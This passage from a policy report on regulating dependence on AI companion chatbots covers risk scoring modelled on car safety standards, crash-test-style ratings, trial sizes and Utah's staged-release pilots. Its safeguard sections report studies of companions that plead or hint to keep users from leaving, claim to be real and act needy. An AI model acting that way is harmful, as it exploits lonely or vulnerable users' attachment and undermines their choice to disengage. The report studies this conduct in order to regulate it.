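Product A gets the highest exposure score because almost all its conversations are about companionship. Product B gets a 3 because 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected from ChatGPT users were about relationships or personal reflection. The controllability scores are guesses. If 90% of Product A's affected users could pull back in time, its total would fall to 8 and its level to ASIL B.

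A trial could replace the guess by asking users to stop for a week and counting how many manage it, but failing to stop may not indicate dependence. In the Zhao trial, about a fifth of the people who finished the two-week break used AI during it. That would score 3 on the car scale, the worst result, although many of them may have used it because they had work to do.

#### Why dependence lowers controllability

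A user who isn't dependent can usually deal with a bad chatbot by closing it. Dependence weakens each of the ways a person might do so. Someone whose use is compulsive may know it is harmful and still go back, as Daniel did when he reinstalled the app within hours. Car engineers also count on other people to help avoid an accident, such as a pedestrian who jumps clear. A friend could help in a similar way by pointing out that Daniel hasn't been out for weeks, but exclusive use leaves fewer friends who would notice. And a person who has handed over important decisions to the chatbot may also rely on it to judge whether they are using it too much.

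Dependence also raises exposure, because the person seeks comfort from the chatbot more often, so the same assistant scores 7 with one user and 9 with another. Engineers can set the score for a car's brakes at the design stage, because a driver's attachment to them doesn't make them harder to control. A chatbot's maker would have to score the hazard for a new user and again for someone who has confided in it for a year.

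#### What the car standard adds and leaves out

ISO 26262 assigns safety levels to individual hazards and the systems that could cause them, so a car's brakes can need far more testing than its radio. This approach would suit Product B because its maker could test emotional conversations and memory to a high standard without doing the same for recipes. The medical software matrix, by contrast, would put the whole assistant in its highest category.

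ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, but a companion that makes people dependent may be working as its designers intended. A separate car standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault and may be a closer model. ISO 26262 also does not account for how many cars a company sells, so a regulator who cared about the total number of dependent users, which could be higher for Product B than for Product A, would have to add a score for scale.

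### Star ratings for companions

A car can meet every legal requirement and still do badly in a crash test by Euro NCAP, an independent body that publishes star ratings. Goutbeek proposes a similar body for AI companions, including general-purpose assistants that people use as companions. It would test chatbots as consumers encounter them, looking for replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, safeguards that weaken over long sessions, and failures that occur only in some languages.

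Goutbeek expects the ratings to push companies to compete on safety, inform users and parents, give public debate better evidence, and uncover illegal practices for regulators to pursue. The EU's AI Office could run the tests, though it is short of resources. Alternatively, governments, consumer groups and health bodies could set up a non-profit, or a few countries could start testing, as Britain did with cars. Goutbeek wants the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the EU was preparing, to make providers show their results to consumers and to stop them from obstructing the testers.

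The record on cars is encouraging. When Euro NCAP began in 1997, EU law required only a basic frontal crash test. The Rover 100 received one star that year, demand collapsed, and its maker withdrew it. A study that Goutbeek cites found that the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Euro NCAP itself estimates that it helped save 78,000 lives in its first two decades, although other improvements in road safety make this figure hard to verify.

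Safety ratings might influence people's choice of chatbot less than their choice of car. Nearly all car buyers want protection in a crash, but people rate flattering chatbots more highly, and someone in love with a character is unlikely to leave it because of a low safety rating. Parents, schools and employers would probably pay more attention. Testers would also have to show that their scores predict harm. Researchers could compare crash ratings with injuries on real roads, but nobody collects comparable records of dependence on chatbots.

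### Toys and age grading

Toy regulators ask what a child of a given age is likely to do with a product. In the United States, an independent laboratory must test toys for children aged 12 and under. Toys for children under three must not contain small parts, which testers identify by checking whether they fit inside a cylinder about the size of a young child's throat. To decide which age group a toy is for, officials consider the maker's label, the advertising and the age group that people commonly associate with the toy.

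Grading chatbots by age, as is done with toys, would stop a company from labelling a cartoon companion "18+" while promoting it to 12-year-olds. Age grades could also reflect how children develop, with one set of tests for a 10-year-old and another for a 17-year-old. But testers have no measure of attachment comparable to the cylinder used to check toys for choking hazards. Age grading also assumes that a parent chooses the toy and can see the child playing with it, whereas children often talk to chatbots alone.

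From 2030, the EU's new toy regulation will require makers to consider children's mental health when they assess digital toys. It could cover a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, but the same chatbot on a teenager's phone would generally not count as a toy.

In *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Branch argues that AI companions have outgrown the toy category. A Tamagotchi, the electronic pet of the 1990s, also prompted children for attention, but its script was limited and most children could easily put it away. A modern companion remembers personal details for months and adapts to the user's mood. Branch compares the change to replacing a chalk game of tic-tac-toe with a slot machine, and would prefer to ban some emotionally immersive companions for minors. Failing that, Branch would presume that companions aimed at adolescents are high-risk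 and would require outside audits before release.

The argument is persuasive about what the products can do, but the evidence does not fully support the comparison to slot machines, since no trial has measured how often AI companions make teenagers dependent. This makes a presumption of high risk easier to defend than a ban, because a company could overturn the presumption with good data.

### Tiers by the role a companion plays

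A regulator could instead classify companions by the role they play in a user's life. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter requirements for roles with more potential for dependence and harm, and gives romantic companion as an example of a high-risk role.

The researchers used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They grouped these into ten roles. The most common were friend (36%), romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%), and the rest included therapist, guardian and soulmate. They then used the model to check for six signs of behavioural addiction, such as using the chatbot to change one's mood, anxiety after quitting, and disruption to daily life.

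The results suggest that a regulator who put only romantic companions in the top risk tier could miss some of the worst effects. Chatbots acting as romantic partners were often associated with mood change (38%) and strong attachment (15%), but disruption to relationships, work or personal goals was more often associated with those acting as coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%). Damage to a person's job or marriage is much closer to harm than using a chatbot to feel better, which is ordinary emotional reliance.

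The coach figure isn't strong evidence that coaching is dangerous, either. People whose lives are already in disorder may be more likely to look for a coach. Reddit posts over-represent very good and very bad experiences, and 62% of these posts came from a single community for Replika users. The language model was used to infer the signs from what people wrote, and its labels matched those of human annotators 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues state that the signs are not diagnoses.

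Products are also hard to classify by role. Product A would be in the romantic tier from the start, but Product C would have no role to classify, and Product B might switch between coach and confidant depending on what the user wanted. One solution would be to require the maker to declare which roles its chatbot may play, then test whether simulated users can draw it into others. An assistant that reliably declined to act as a romantic partner could stay in a lower tier, though it would still need testing as a coach.

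### Where the comparisons fail

Regulators can't measure exposure to a chatbot by minutes of use or a warmth setting the way they measure a drug dose in milligrams. Every 10-milligram tablet of a drug contains the same amount, but two people who spend an hour with Product B may have entirely different conversations, and the Kirk trials found that more warmth doesn't always produce more attachment.

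AI companions also have benefits that cigarettes lack, such as brief relief from loneliness, and lonely people may have the most to gain. Rules designed to minimise use, as tobacco rules are, could deprive some people of their main comfort. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, the law professor Clare Huntington looks to family law instead. Family law already intervenes in relationships to deal with abuse, neglect and unequal power, without treating attachment as a defect.

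Unlike pills, a chatbot's words may have free speech protection in the United States. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. According to Issues in Science and Technology, opponents of the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate in 2024 but died in the House, also argued that it would violate the First Amendment. Courts haven't settled whether the protection extends to chatbots. In 2025, the judge in the Garcia case declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, and the case settled before any final ruling. A duty to test companion chatbots is probably easier to defend in court than a ban on chatbots saying they love their users.

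Finally, frequent updates cause the same problem here as in medical testing. A risk class would have to specify the version it covers and lapse when the provider substantially changes the chatbot's manner or memory.

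## How much evidence to require before release

A risk class protects people only if it comes with duties. For a romantic companion app, these could range from a signed statement that the app is safe to a six-month trial that a regulator must accept before the app goes on sale. People disagree sharply about how much to require, partly because nobody knows how often companions cause lasting harm.

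### Bernstein's case for approval

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) argues that companies should have to prove an AI companion is safe before they launch it, as drug makers do. A company would have to show that its guardrails work and that the product doesn't foster excessive use or displace human relationships. Like Gennari and Palmieri, Bernstein would judge a product by its impact rather than its maker's intent.

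Approval does nothing about companions already on sale, so Bernstein considers recall the more urgent power. A regulator could order a harmful companion off the market until its maker fixed it, often through a remote software update like those carmakers now use. Bernstein expects few forced recalls. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know the regulator can act if they don't. Companies would also have to report harms and changes in how people use their products. Bernstein sees the proposed bans on companions for minors as recalls, since a company could bring back a redesigned product.

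Bernstein also argues that no company can fix the problem alone, because one that makes its companion less addictive will lose users to rivals. The evidence partly supports this. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering chatbots, but in the Kirk trials most of the warmer models' advantage in engagement disappeared within a month.

The brief claims that companions "demonstrably harm public health", which is stronger than the evidence on dependence allows. Some of its support comes from research on social media, and some from correlations between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. But the case for approval doesn't depend on proof of harm. A drug company has to run trials even if nobody has shown that its drug is dangerous, because otherwise its customers would be the first to find out. Bernstein similarly argues that delay turns all of a chatbot's users into the test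 population.

### The case against approval

Registering a medical device with the FDA costs $11,423 a year, according to *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Paperwork before and after release would cost more, and the article argues that these costs would make cheap support harder to get when therapists are scarce. It cites a study by the maker of the support app Ash in which 72% of users reported less loneliness after ten weeks. The article mentions no comparison group, and people who download a support app at a low point might feel better ten weeks later even without it.

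Reason accepts device rules for apps that claim to treat depression but objects to extending them to wellness apps. It thinks the FDA was considering that extension in November 2025, although the committee's meeting formally covered only products intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, worries more about lost benefits and overreach. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* argues that bans would deprive young people of support that is available day and night and a private place to practise social skills. It also warns that the original CHAT Act, a US Senate bill about AI companions, would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Siri. Ambrose, an ITIF analyst, welcomes a revised bill that sorts chatbots into tiers. Overreach is a risk, but rules that covered only companion apps would miss most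 people who seek comfort from AI, because they use general-purpose assistants.

Ambrose also thinks the causal evidence is too weak to support comparisons with tobacco. Every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another. This difference is a good reason not to ban all chatbots, but it is also a reason to test each one.

Requiring more evidence also delays release. Brookings' *Why AI companies need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an earlier commentary that makes the same case as Bernstein, says it takes about nine years to bring a drug to market and seven for a medical device. A chatbot would be obsolete after seven years, but it doesn't need the laboratory and animal work that takes up much of a drug's nine years, so the realistic delay is the length of a human trial. Even a three-month delay matters to a company like OpenAI,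 which released GPT-6 Astra about a month after its August update to ChatGPT.

### What the two sides disagree about

Neither side opposes testing in principle. Ambrose praises a Utah law, HB 452, that calls for testing to ensure that a mental health chatbot poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. That standard is arguably harder to meet than anything in Bernstein's brief. Bernstein does not want to test bots that answer questions about phone plans.

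People disagree about what should happen while the evidence is missing. If a product must wait for approval, people who would have benefited go without it, but if it is sold without approval, it may harm people. ITIF wants more research and rules against documented harms. Mitch Prinstein (2025), the American Psychological Association's chief of psychology, told a US Senate hearing that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", because decades of research on adolescent development already indicate the risks. That research gives good reasons to expect harm in teenagers, but it doesn't measure how much harm a particular chatbot does.

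The amount of evidence required before release should depend on how easily a mistake can be undone. If an assistant's new recipe feature turns out badly, the maker can remove it and few people will mind. Removing a companion AI hurts the people who have become attached to it, and more people become attached the longer it is on sale. This is the best reason to require evidence early from products that encourage attachment, and it doesn't apply to most other software.

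### Self-certification and independent audit

The least demanding option short of approval is self-certification, in which the provider tests its own product and signs a statement that it meets a published standard. This is quick and cheap, and a regulator can punish false statements. Ambrose favours a voluntary version in which industry groups agree on baseline standards.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies can't be relied on to test themselves. A company that wants to launch will tend to design tests that confirm its product is ready, and will put off looking for harms that emerge slowly. Its testers are also mostly adults with technical jobs, and a child may see ordinary friendliness in a message that a security researcher recognises as manipulative. Williams and Scurrell would therefore give the testing to outside evaluators, including child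 psychologists and specialists in ageing, who don't depend financially on the companies they assess.

Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that audits can also fail, since evaluators may come under commercial influence and auditing can become a routine that produces documents without making anyone safer. They suggest measuring how many of the known risks at each stage of life have a test, a baseline and a threshold for action. This would reveal if an auditor had never tested for dependence in teenagers, but even a complete set of tests could predict harm badly. Williams and Scurrell also have not shown that outside evaluators find more problems than a company's own staff.

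### Staged release in Utah

A third option is to release a product to a few people under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI began prescribing acne treatments to adults in October 2026. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward each day. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

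Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and sends the state monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The earlier testing matters because 100 patients are enough to reveal only common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100. With 600 patients, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

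An older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, has larger stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. All results from the first five months came from the first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

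A chatbot would need different stages because dependence can take months to develop. A dermatologist can judge the same day whether a prescription matches a photograph, but nobody reading Daniel's January chats about recipes could have known that he would be dependent by June. Each stage should therefore also have a minimum length, such as three months with 1,000 users, because a provider that needed only 100 satisfied users to move to the next stage might do so within an hour.

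Human review would also have to work differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a draft Utah bill on clinical AI defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. No reviewer could do that for a chatbot that replies within seconds. Reviewers could instead read a sample of conversations afterwards, with users' consent, and interview some of the users.

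Utah's contract with Nolla would also need to name psychological harm if it were adapted for a companion. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the arrangement is not an endorsement, and it expressly preserves legal remedies for people who are physically harmed. Utah signed an agreement for a similar product in December 2024 with ElizaChat, the developer of a wellness chatbot for teenagers. The company had to set up a way of passing severe cases to trusted adults, and it got 30 days to correct the app if it strayed into therapy that requires a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

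### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a provider gives an AI companion to 2,000 people and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. If the true rate of that harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^2000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%. The trial therefore rules out only rates above that level, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of participants gives roughly the same answer.

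A rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 cases among Product A's two million users and 600,000 among Product B's 400 million. If the researchers would notice only half the cases, the limit doubles to 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants.

Trials are better at measuring changes in something everyone has to some degree, such as loneliness. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

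*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about the size of the change in loneliness when ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group.

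Researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for how lonely each participant was at the start. If loneliness scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, to 800 per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers must recruit 1,000 per group to finish with 800.

Even an effect of 0.10 can harm many people when a product is widely used. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the loneliest 5% of people are in serious difficulty. If everyone's score rose by 0.10 standard deviations, about 6.1% would be above the same threshold. That would be roughly 4.5 million more people for Product B and about 22,000 for Product A. A regulator could reasonably require more precise evidence for a product with more users. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes four times as many people as detecting one of 0.10, or about 6,280 per group,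 which is easy to recruit from Product B's 400 million users.

The provider should have to show that any harm is smaller than a stated size, as in the FDA's tests of abuse potential. The trial that compared Replika with word games had about 78 people per group. With groups of that size, even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with an increase in loneliness of about 0.3 standard deviations. If a companion truly has no effect, a trial would need 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 0.10 standard deviations.

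### Why four weeks can be too short

A four-week trial starting when Daniel installed his chatbot would have shown him asking for recipes. A three-month trial might have shown him starting to confide in it, and a six-month trial would have shown his dependence. Even the six-month trial would have ended before August, when his sister stopped phoning.

When harm builds up slowly and steadily, a provider also learns far more by following a moderate number of people for longer than by enrolling a huge number for a month. Suppose a companion makes its users lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations a month. After one month, researchers would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the change. After six months, the difference would be 0.12 standard deviations, and 1,090 people per group would be enough. After a year, researchers would need only 273 per group.

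Short trials can also mislead about the direction of an effect. Relief after a conversation is immediate, but losing a friendship takes months, so a companion AI that looks beneficial at four weeks could look harmful at forty.

No fixed trial length will catch every effect, since some may take years to appear. A provider can run a trial of several months before full release and keep following the same participants afterwards. It also needs to follow the people who drop out, because they may include both those who got bored and those whose lives were getting much worse.

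### Comparison groups

A trial needs both a group with no companion and a group that uses a plainer version of the same chatbot. Comparing the plainer version with the full one helps show whether the features that build a bond cause any harm. If only the full version makes people lonelier, the maker can fix the product without withdrawing it.

Keeping people away from chatbots is difficult when so many already use them. If a fifth of the no-companion group started using a rival app with the same effect, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 2,450 people per group instead of 1,570. For a general-purpose assistant, it is usually more practical to compare the new version with the one already on sale. HB 452's comparison with a licensed therapist makes sense for a therapy chatbot, but a romantic companion has no obvious human equivalent. A loving partner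 would be an unfair comparison, because most users can't simply choose to have one.

### Stopping rules

A trial needs stopping rules written before it starts. An independent board should be able to see the results as they arrive and halt the trial if participants are getting worse. If the board used the ordinary 5% significance threshold at each of five evenly spaced checks, a harmless product would have about a 14% chance of failing at least one, so the early checks need a stricter threshold.

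A serious event, such as a suicide attempt, should prompt an immediate review of that person's conversations. The board has to determine what the chatbot wrote and whether a safeguard failed. The event shouldn't automatically end the trial, though. Even if the chatbot had no effect, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one suicide among 3,140 adults followed for six months, based on the worldwide average rate.

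The stopping rules should let a board end the trial early if it sees harm, but not because results are good at week eight, since slow harm may not have appeared yet. The researchers also need a plan for participants who have become attached, including notice before access ends and someone to talk to. Cutting off a dependent user without warning could cause the distress the trial is meant to measure.

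### Trials with minors

Researchers should normally complete a trial with adults before enrolling minors, and the first minors enrolled should be older teenagers who already use chatbots. KSL reports that Nolla's medical adviser hopes to follow a similar order for acne, extending the pilot to patients aged 13 and over if the adult data are good. This order is sensible, but adult results can't show whether a companion chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old.

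A supervised study of 500 teenagers could be less risky than releasing an AI companion untested, even though it may seem wrong to give teenagers a companion to see whether it harms them. Without a trial, a company may release the same companion to millions of teenagers with nobody checking on them. The study would need to get consent from both parents and teenagers, let participants leave at any time, and have a clinician follow up on warning signs. If an ethics committee still considers the product too dangerous with these safeguards, that is a strong reason not to sell it to teenagers.

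Studies that require parental consent will miss teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents, and these may be the ones who rely on it most. Simulated users can fill part of this gap. Williams and Scurrell suggest defining them by traits such as a limited ability to disengage, which would let a provider test how its chatbot treats a vulnerable 13-year-old without involving a real child.

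### An illustrative graded standard

The standard below is original to this report. No regulator has adopted it, and its thresholds are judgements that others could reasonably set differently. It classifies products by their behaviour and marketing, and requires more evidence for products that do more to build a bond with the user.

| | Low class | Middle class | High class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Bots that keep to a narrow task | Assistants that people can confide in | Chatbots that a maker sells as companions, or that readily act as one in tests |
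| Behavioural tests | Single replies, plus attempts to draw the bot off its task | Long conversations with simulated users over several sessions | The same, plus simulated relationships lasting months and attempts to leave |
| Human trial | None | New version against the current one | Product against a plainer version and no companion |
| People per group | None | 1,570, or 6,280 above 100 million weekly users | The same |
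| Duration | None | 12 weeks | Six months with a one-week break, then follow-up to a year |
| Vulnerable groups | Simulated children and distressed users | Separate results for isolated people and heavy users, and a separate study before release to minors | The same, with adults only until a trial with minors succeeds |
| Independent review | Provider's signed statement, with spot checks | Accredited auditor checks the tests and the trial | Independent team runs the trial and the regulator decides |
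| Access during the trial | Full release | Up to 1% of users | Up to 10,000 adults |

To pass a human trial, the provider would have to rule out an increase in loneliness of more than 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.05 for a product with over 100 million weekly users. It would also have to report how many people became substantially worse on a dependence questionnaire named in advance. The trials are too small to give precise results for every vulnerable group, so the results for separate groups are better for detecting a large problem than for ruling out a small one. Testing whether a product affects isolated people more than others by 0.10 standard deviations takes about four times as many participants as testing for an average effect of that size.

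#### Product A

The romantic companion is in the high class. It is already on sale, so the standard would apply to its next major version, and a regulator could set a deadline for testing the current one. The test would need three groups of 1,570 people, or 4,710 in total, and researchers would have to recruit about 5,900 if a fifth dropped out. Paying them an assumed $200 each would cost about $1.2 million. If Product A's two million users each pay $10 a month, the payments would equal 6% of one month's revenue, and the FDA's annual fee would be less than 0.1%.

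A start-up with 5,000 customers paying the same price would need nearly two years' revenue to cover those payments, so the cost objection is right about small companies. The standard lets such a company sell to up to 10,000 adults during the trial, and a regulator could also let several small companies share a comparison group.

Product A might not pass a limit on separation distress. In the Kirk trials, relationship-seeking models raised this distress by 6 points out of 100 compared with relationship-avoiding ones, so a regulator that tolerated an increase of only 3 points would have to reject a companion with the same effect. But missing a companion isn't always a harm, since people also miss their friends. It would be fairer to treat this result as a reason for closer review and let the maker show that users were less lonely or had gained something else they valued.

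#### Product B

The general-purpose assistant is in the middle class. Its maker would compare a new version with the current one in two groups of 6,280 people, and would recruit about 15,700, or one in 25,000 of its users, to allow for dropouts. The main drawback is the 12-week wait, during which more than 99% of users would keep the current version. The maker could shorten the wait for most functions by using the new model for code and spreadsheets and the current one for emotional conversations, although people often switch between such tasks and emotional conversation without warning.

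The trial would provide little evidence about rare dependence. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a group of 6,280 would contain about nine people with heightened attachment, and doubling the rate would add only nine more. Staged release can detect a change that no trial of ordinary size could, because 1% of Product B's users is 4 million people, and doubling the rate among them would add 6,000. To measure the change, the maker could have human reviewers check a random sample of flagged users from each version.

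If a change to Product B's character let simulated users easily get it to act as a romantic partner, the product would move to the high class. Its maker could avoid this by training it to decline the role.

#### Product C

The shop's bot is in the low class. The shop, or the company that supplies the bot, would check how it responds to a customer who mentions a terrible week, and whether simulated customers can get it to act as a confidant. This might take a few days. If the bot failed, the shop could tighten its instructions and test it again. The shop would not need a trial or a waiting period, which addresses the complaint that rules for companions burden retailers.

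### Which updates should reopen the evidence

The provider should repeat the behavioural tests for every update, since they are cheap. A new human trial makes sense only when a change could plausibly alter how people bond with the chatbot, such as a new underlying model, longer memory, a voice, unprompted messages or opening the product to minors. Correcting a recipe the chatbot gives or speeding up its replies would not call for one.

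A measurable increase or decrease in the chatbot's warmth should also count, because attachment in the Kirk trials peaked at moderate warmth.

A change in how the company makes money is harder to classify. Bernstein notes that a company's incentives can shift after its product goes on sale. If Product A dropped its subscription and began selling advertising, its maker would start to gain from longer conversations, though the character's replies might not change immediately. It would be enough to repeat the behavioural tests at once and again a few months later, and to require a trial if the replies had changed.

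Each update should be compared with the version that passed the last full trial. Otherwise a product can get steadily worse without failing. If each of ten updates made users lonelier by 0.03 standard deviations, each would be within the 0.10 limit when compared with the previous version, but the total increase would be 0.30, three times the limit.

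## Which safeguards to build in and how to test them

A provider whose chatbot fails a trial has to change the product. The usual changes each target a different step towards dependence. Some discourage attachment, some interrupt the routine of using the chatbot, and others keep the user in touch with people. Laws already require several of these changes, but lawmakers mostly acted before anyone had tested whether the changes work.

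### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Lawmakers who require these notices hope that reminding people they are talking to a machine will make them less attached to it. Two experiments give this idea some support. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 university students exchanged answers to personal questions for about 15 minutes with a partner whose answers a person or a language model had written in advance. Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to it, but they still formed some bond. Because the experiments tested a label at a first meeting, they reveal little about how repeated reminders affect someone who has used a companion for a year and always knew it was an AI.

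Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, think such reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people often confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding deepens the attachment. A reminder that their main source of support isn't a person could also make isolated people feel more alone and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't report a trial.

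By contrast, Li and colleagues think a single notice may not prevent attachment. They propose reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect the most distress. A provider could test both views by randomly assigning users to a notice at sign-up, reminders at fixed intervals, or reminders during emotional conversations. It would measure loneliness the same evening and separation distress a month later, and report results for lonely users separately.

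Until then, the safest choice seems to be a notice at sign-up and an honest answer whenever the user asks. Shi and colleagues propose that the first notice warn that regular use may come to include emotional support and may weaken the user's preference for human connection. Users may not know this, though they already know that a chatbot is a machine.

### Break prompts and time limits

Break prompts are meant to interrupt routine use. In August 2025, OpenAI added gentle reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the company's safety researchers had suggested them months earlier, after its study with MIT, but that some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

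The most relevant experiment comes from gambling. The Norwegian operator Norsk Tipping already made online players stop for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes an experiment in which some players had to stop for five or fifteen minutes instead. According to *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, those given the fifteen-minute break then voluntarily stayed away disproportionately longer.

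Messages that don't enforce a break have a weaker record. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviewed nine studies of generic pop-up messages and found mixed results. In one study, warnings restrained gamblers who were winning but not those who were losing. If chatbot users respond similarly, prompts may be least effective for people who are already upset.

Most prompts also depend on the length of a session, which may be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may indicate dependence better. Someone who opens an app thirty times a day for five minutes at a time spends two and a half hours on it without having a long session.

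A forced break could be dangerous if it cut off someone who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the crisis response has to override the timer. A break could also send the user to another app. A trial should therefore compare no prompt, a message the user can dismiss, and a fifteen-minute break, and measure participants' total use of all chatbots over a week. Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break from AI assistants made people slightly less lonely, but a fifteen-minute break may not have the same effect.

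### A less affectionate manner

Reducing relationship-seeking behaviour should slow attachment. However, the effect peaked at moderate warmth in the steering-vector trials, so a provider needs to test several settings.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) followed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion. The companions quickly escalated the relationship, expressed neediness and claimed to be real. The study advises developers to have companions match the intimacy the user expresses. This makes sense as an upper limit, but as a target it would have the companion declare its love to a lonely man who declared his on the second evening.

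Making an existing companion colder carries its own risk, because some users grieve when their companion's personality changes (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes how another safeguard, standardised replies to someone in distress, can break the sense of authenticity that people look for in these conversations. It would be safer to start new users on the colder version and test the change separately on people who are already attached. Testers could then measure separation distress in both groups during a planned break from the companion.

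### No emotional appeals at goodbye

A user who says goodbye has already decided to stop, so an appeal to stay directly undermines their self-control. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how common these appeals are. They had a language model pose as a user on six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The companion's response was manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative responses, so a companion app can operate without them.

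De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with an AI companion built for the study for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When it wished them well, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. When it pleaded that it needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Removing the appeals would therefore take away little that users value. It might also help the maker, because in a further experiment the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app.

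In three sets of chatbot conversations, however, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell, although the share was higher in longer conversations. A maker could also move the same appeals into notifications the next morning.

The audit is easy to repeat before release, but 200 goodbyes without a manipulative reply rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. At that rate, if each of Product A's two million users said goodbye once a day, the chatbot would still send 30,000 manipulative replies daily. The test should also include simulated relationships that have lasted months and some goodbyes that suggest suicide, because a chatbot trained to accept every goodbye politely might simply say good night to a user who may be suicidal.

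### Limits on memory

Memory makes separate conversations feel like one relationship. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes it as necessary for an ongoing relationship with a user. Zhu and colleagues quote a person who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot and acknowledged that talking to a single, consistent companion had strengthened the attachment. Limiting memory should interrupt that continuity, but the experimental support is weak because memory made little difference to most measures in the month-long steering-vector trial.

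The same continuity can protect someone. Suppose Amira, who is 16, tells Product B late one night that she has been thinking about suicide, and the next afternoon asks it to help her find a new home for her cat. A system that can connect the two messages has a reason to ask how she is and whether she has talked to anyone, whereas one that has forgotten the first would treat the second as a routine request and write an advert for the cat.

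Roeingh calls this conflict the memory paradox. The safety exception in the proposed KIDS Act helps only if the provider has kept the relevant information, but the provider has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. If the provider switched memory off altogether, it would have nothing to consult.

A provider could instead keep different memories for different purposes. Practical facts, such as an allergy, could last until the user deletes them. Memory for relational details, such as pet names, shared jokes and the date of the first chat, could be off by default. If a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would save a short safety note with the date, the concern and the help offered. It could use the note only to check on the user's safety, and the note would expire after perhaps 30 days. In Amira's case, the chatbot could ask about last night without adding that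 it had missed her.

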